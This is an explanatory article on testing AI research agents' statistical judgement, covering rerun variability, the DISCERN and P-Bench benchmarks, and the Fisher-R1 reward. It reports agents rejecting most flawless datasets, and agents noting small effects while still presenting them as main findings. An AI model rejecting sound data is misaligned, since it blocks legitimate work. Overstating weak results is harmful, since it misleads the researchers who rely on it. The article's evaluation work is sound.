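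The agent's other mistake was to try several analyses and give too much weight to the one with the lowest p-value. In the shuffled chimpanzee data, one model gave p-values of 0.012 for sex, 0.144 for help and 0.308 for age. In a second model, nothing was significant. The agent reported all of these results but still answered "a weak yes", with a score of 60. Across six tests, chance alone can produce at least one p-value as low as 0.012 up to about 7% of the time.

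In a separate analysis, the team broke the work into steps and used a language model to compare each step's outputs across repeated runs. The choice of main variable varied least between runs and the conclusion varied most, which fits the finding that Kosmos was weaker at interpretation than at analysis.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

Asking an agent how stable its answer is would take less computation than running it 200 times. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second copy of the agent read each finished analysis and estimate how many of 100 repeats would give a higher score. The correlation between its estimates and the actual share was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, so the agent usually avoided strong predictions. The second copy couldn't run code, and it might have done better if it could.

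### Comparison with human analysts

Human analysts are inconsistent too. The red-card data come from a project in which 29 research teams tested the same hypothesis. Three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the agent's scale, and 76% counted as "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs. With only 29 human reports, that difference could easily be chance. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. A user who got two runs from the same cluster would think the agent was more consistent than it is.

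The study tested one agent, mostly with one kind of shuffling, and its model, GPT-5.2-Codex, is no longer current. The agent's error rates may not apply to newer models, but a laboratory can reuse the method.

### DISCERN and the cost of false alarms

Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, tested whether agents make sound judgements at different stages of research. The benchmark has 203 tasks in eight areas of the life sciences, at three levels:

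| Level | Tasks | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | 79 | Finding and fixing faults in the data, and accepting data that have none |
| Analysis | 102 | Correct results, spotting the problem, a suitable method, and conclusions that reflect the limits |
| Hypotheses | 22 | Support from the evidence, sound reasoning and novelty |

In one analysis task, the agent must find the regions of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The software's default setting suits narrow regions, but this mark covers broad ones. With the default, the program runs normally and produces a result that looks complete but underestimates the marked area.

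GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall of the eight models ranked, with 78.1 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 75.8 and Claude Opus 5 with 75.6. Agents earned a perfect score in 60.8% of data-integrity evaluations, 34.2% of analysis evaluations and 0.6% of hypothesis evaluations.

The agents often rejected good data. Each model received eight datasets with no planted fault, and together the models correctly accepted only 19 of 64. GPT-6 Astra accepted one of its eight and Claude Opus 5 accepted five, though eight datasets are too few to rank the models. A laboratory that tested agents only on flawed data would have mistaken these rejections for good judgement, so the trivial-effect test should also include a case with a large effect.

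Agents also noticed problems without changing their conclusions enough. Agents got full credit for spotting the problem in 425 analysis evaluations, but in 126 of those (30%) they got only half credit for reflecting it in their conclusions. A test should therefore score the final claim, because an agent can mention that an effect is small and still present it as the main discovery.

Being selective didn't guarantee more novel hypotheses either. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a hypothesis in 18% of eligible tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 81%. Their average novelty scores were almost the same, at 41.7 and 41.2, though Sol's average comes from only a handful of hypotheses. Across all models, 44 of 94 hypotheses got no credit for novelty.

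DISCERN doesn't directly test whether an agent can tell a statistically significant effect from an important one. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues also say they don't know whether the hypotheses are worth following up. Language models scored the hypotheses, though the researchers reviewed every score.

### P-Bench and Fisher-R1

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies an earlier step, whether an agent can get the p-value right. Its benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. For each task, the agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical method, runs it, and reports a p-value and whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

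The "Raw" score counts correct decisions. The "Strict" score also requires a p-value close to that of the reference analysis. Two p-values count as close if their equivalent z-scores in a two-sided test differ by less than 0.5.

They also trained an agent, Fisher-R1, on simulated tasks. It first learned from worked examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised with a reward for each attempt:

reward = 0.9 × e^(−|z_reported − z_reference|) + 0.1 × (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0)

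Values of z above 5 count as 5, and an attempt without code or a readable answer scores zero. The table shows average success on a single attempt.

| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B (the same Qwen model after training) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

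GPT-5.4 got 58.3% of decisions right on hard tasks, which is poor because random guessing would get half right. In one example, it detected extreme values in a cancer dataset but still used a method that those values distort, and it reported an association that a more suitable test did not support.

Training helped a small model match or beat a much larger one on most measures. Part of the gain came from completing more attempts. In a smaller version of Fisher-R1, operational failures fell from 185 to 36 out of 425 attempts, while errors in choosing a method fell from 50 to 29.

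### Does learning to reject correctly improve judgement of importance?

The evaluation by Miao, Mu and colleagues probably can't show by itself whether an agent mistakes statistical significance for scientific value, because the reward depends only on the p-value and the decision. An agent earns the same reward for a difference of 0.02 standard deviations with 50,000 people per group as for a difference of 0.40 with 125 per group, since both have a p-value of 0.0016. Miao, Mu and colleagues state that their evaluation doesn't assess practical significance or correction for multiple testing.

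Handling outliers and repeated measurements correctly could help indirectly. An agent that does so will report fewer false positives, and its confidence intervals should be more accurate, which is necessary for judging the size of an effect. Fisher-R1 also has to state the effect and its interval in every answer, although neither affects the reward.

Training could also make the error worse, because every task ends with a decision at 0.05 and the agent practises sorting results into significant and not significant. The simulated tasks have three effect sizes, null, borderline and medium, and the team sets the borderline size so that its significance is uncertain. None is a trivial effect that a huge sample makes overwhelmingly significant.

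Running the threshold and trivial-effect tests on the Qwen model before and after training would show which of these happens. Developers could also change the reward. The program that generates the tasks already controls the effect and sample sizes, so it could add a smallest effect of interest to each task and reward the model for correctly answering "matters", "too small to matter" or "undecided".

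### How many runs and how many datasets

In the sanity checks, five to ten runs settled the result for eight of the eleven datasets. The red-card dataset needed about 15. For the schools dataset, samples of fewer than about 50 runs agreed with the full result less than half the time, and the mortgage dataset didn't settle until about 100. Even 100 may be too few, because the checks compared smaller samples with the result from those same 100 runs. The 95% interval for the mortgage average is 50.2 to 56.7, so another 100 runs might fail the Yes check.

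Two or three runs can be worse than none. If they all happen to score above 50, every average drawn from them is also above 50, and the Yes check gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

A short test can miss rare failures. An agent that makes no errors in 20 runs could still have an error rate of up to 14%. No errors in 100 runs lowers that limit to 3%.

More runs on one dataset can't show how the agent behaves on others, just as measuring more cells from one mouse reveals little about mice in general. In DISCERN, the ranking of models by computing effort was nearly the same in all eight fields, but the ranking by scientific judgement varied widely between fields. A sensible start is ten runs on each of ten datasets from the laboratory's own field, with more runs on any dataset where the answers disagree. The laboratory should repeat the tests when the developer changes the model.

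Checking a single finding can take fewer agent runs. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a pilot in which 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on stock-market data over 450 runs. The method that replaced the pilot lists the reasonable analysis choices once and then works through them, using eight agent sessions per paper. This method measures how much a result depends on the analysis, but not how often an agent working on its own would overrate the result.

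### Datasets the model may remember

An agent may recall published findings in these tests too. Bertran and colleagues rated the red-card data as the most likely of their three datasets to be familiar to models. The sanity checks used the same data, and Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen the BLADE datasets in training. Memory can't fully explain the answers, since the agent's average on shuffled red-card data was only 23. But it might influence the answer when the effect is weak, and the red-card data was one of the two datasets where the agent said "yes" to an effect of 1%.

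Miao, Mu and colleagues checked that the P-Bench questions don't closely resemble those they used to train Fisher-R1. The underlying Qwen model may still have been trained on the published papers behind the benchmark.

A laboratory with no unpublished data can plant an effect in a well-known dataset, in the opposite direction to the published one, so that an agent answering from memory gets it wrong. Bertran and colleagues did something similar with a recent trial of programmers by reversing the hypothesis. Replacing the column names with generic ones is another check, but it removes information the agent needs to judge importance. The laboratory should keep its test data and answers private, or later models may learn them.
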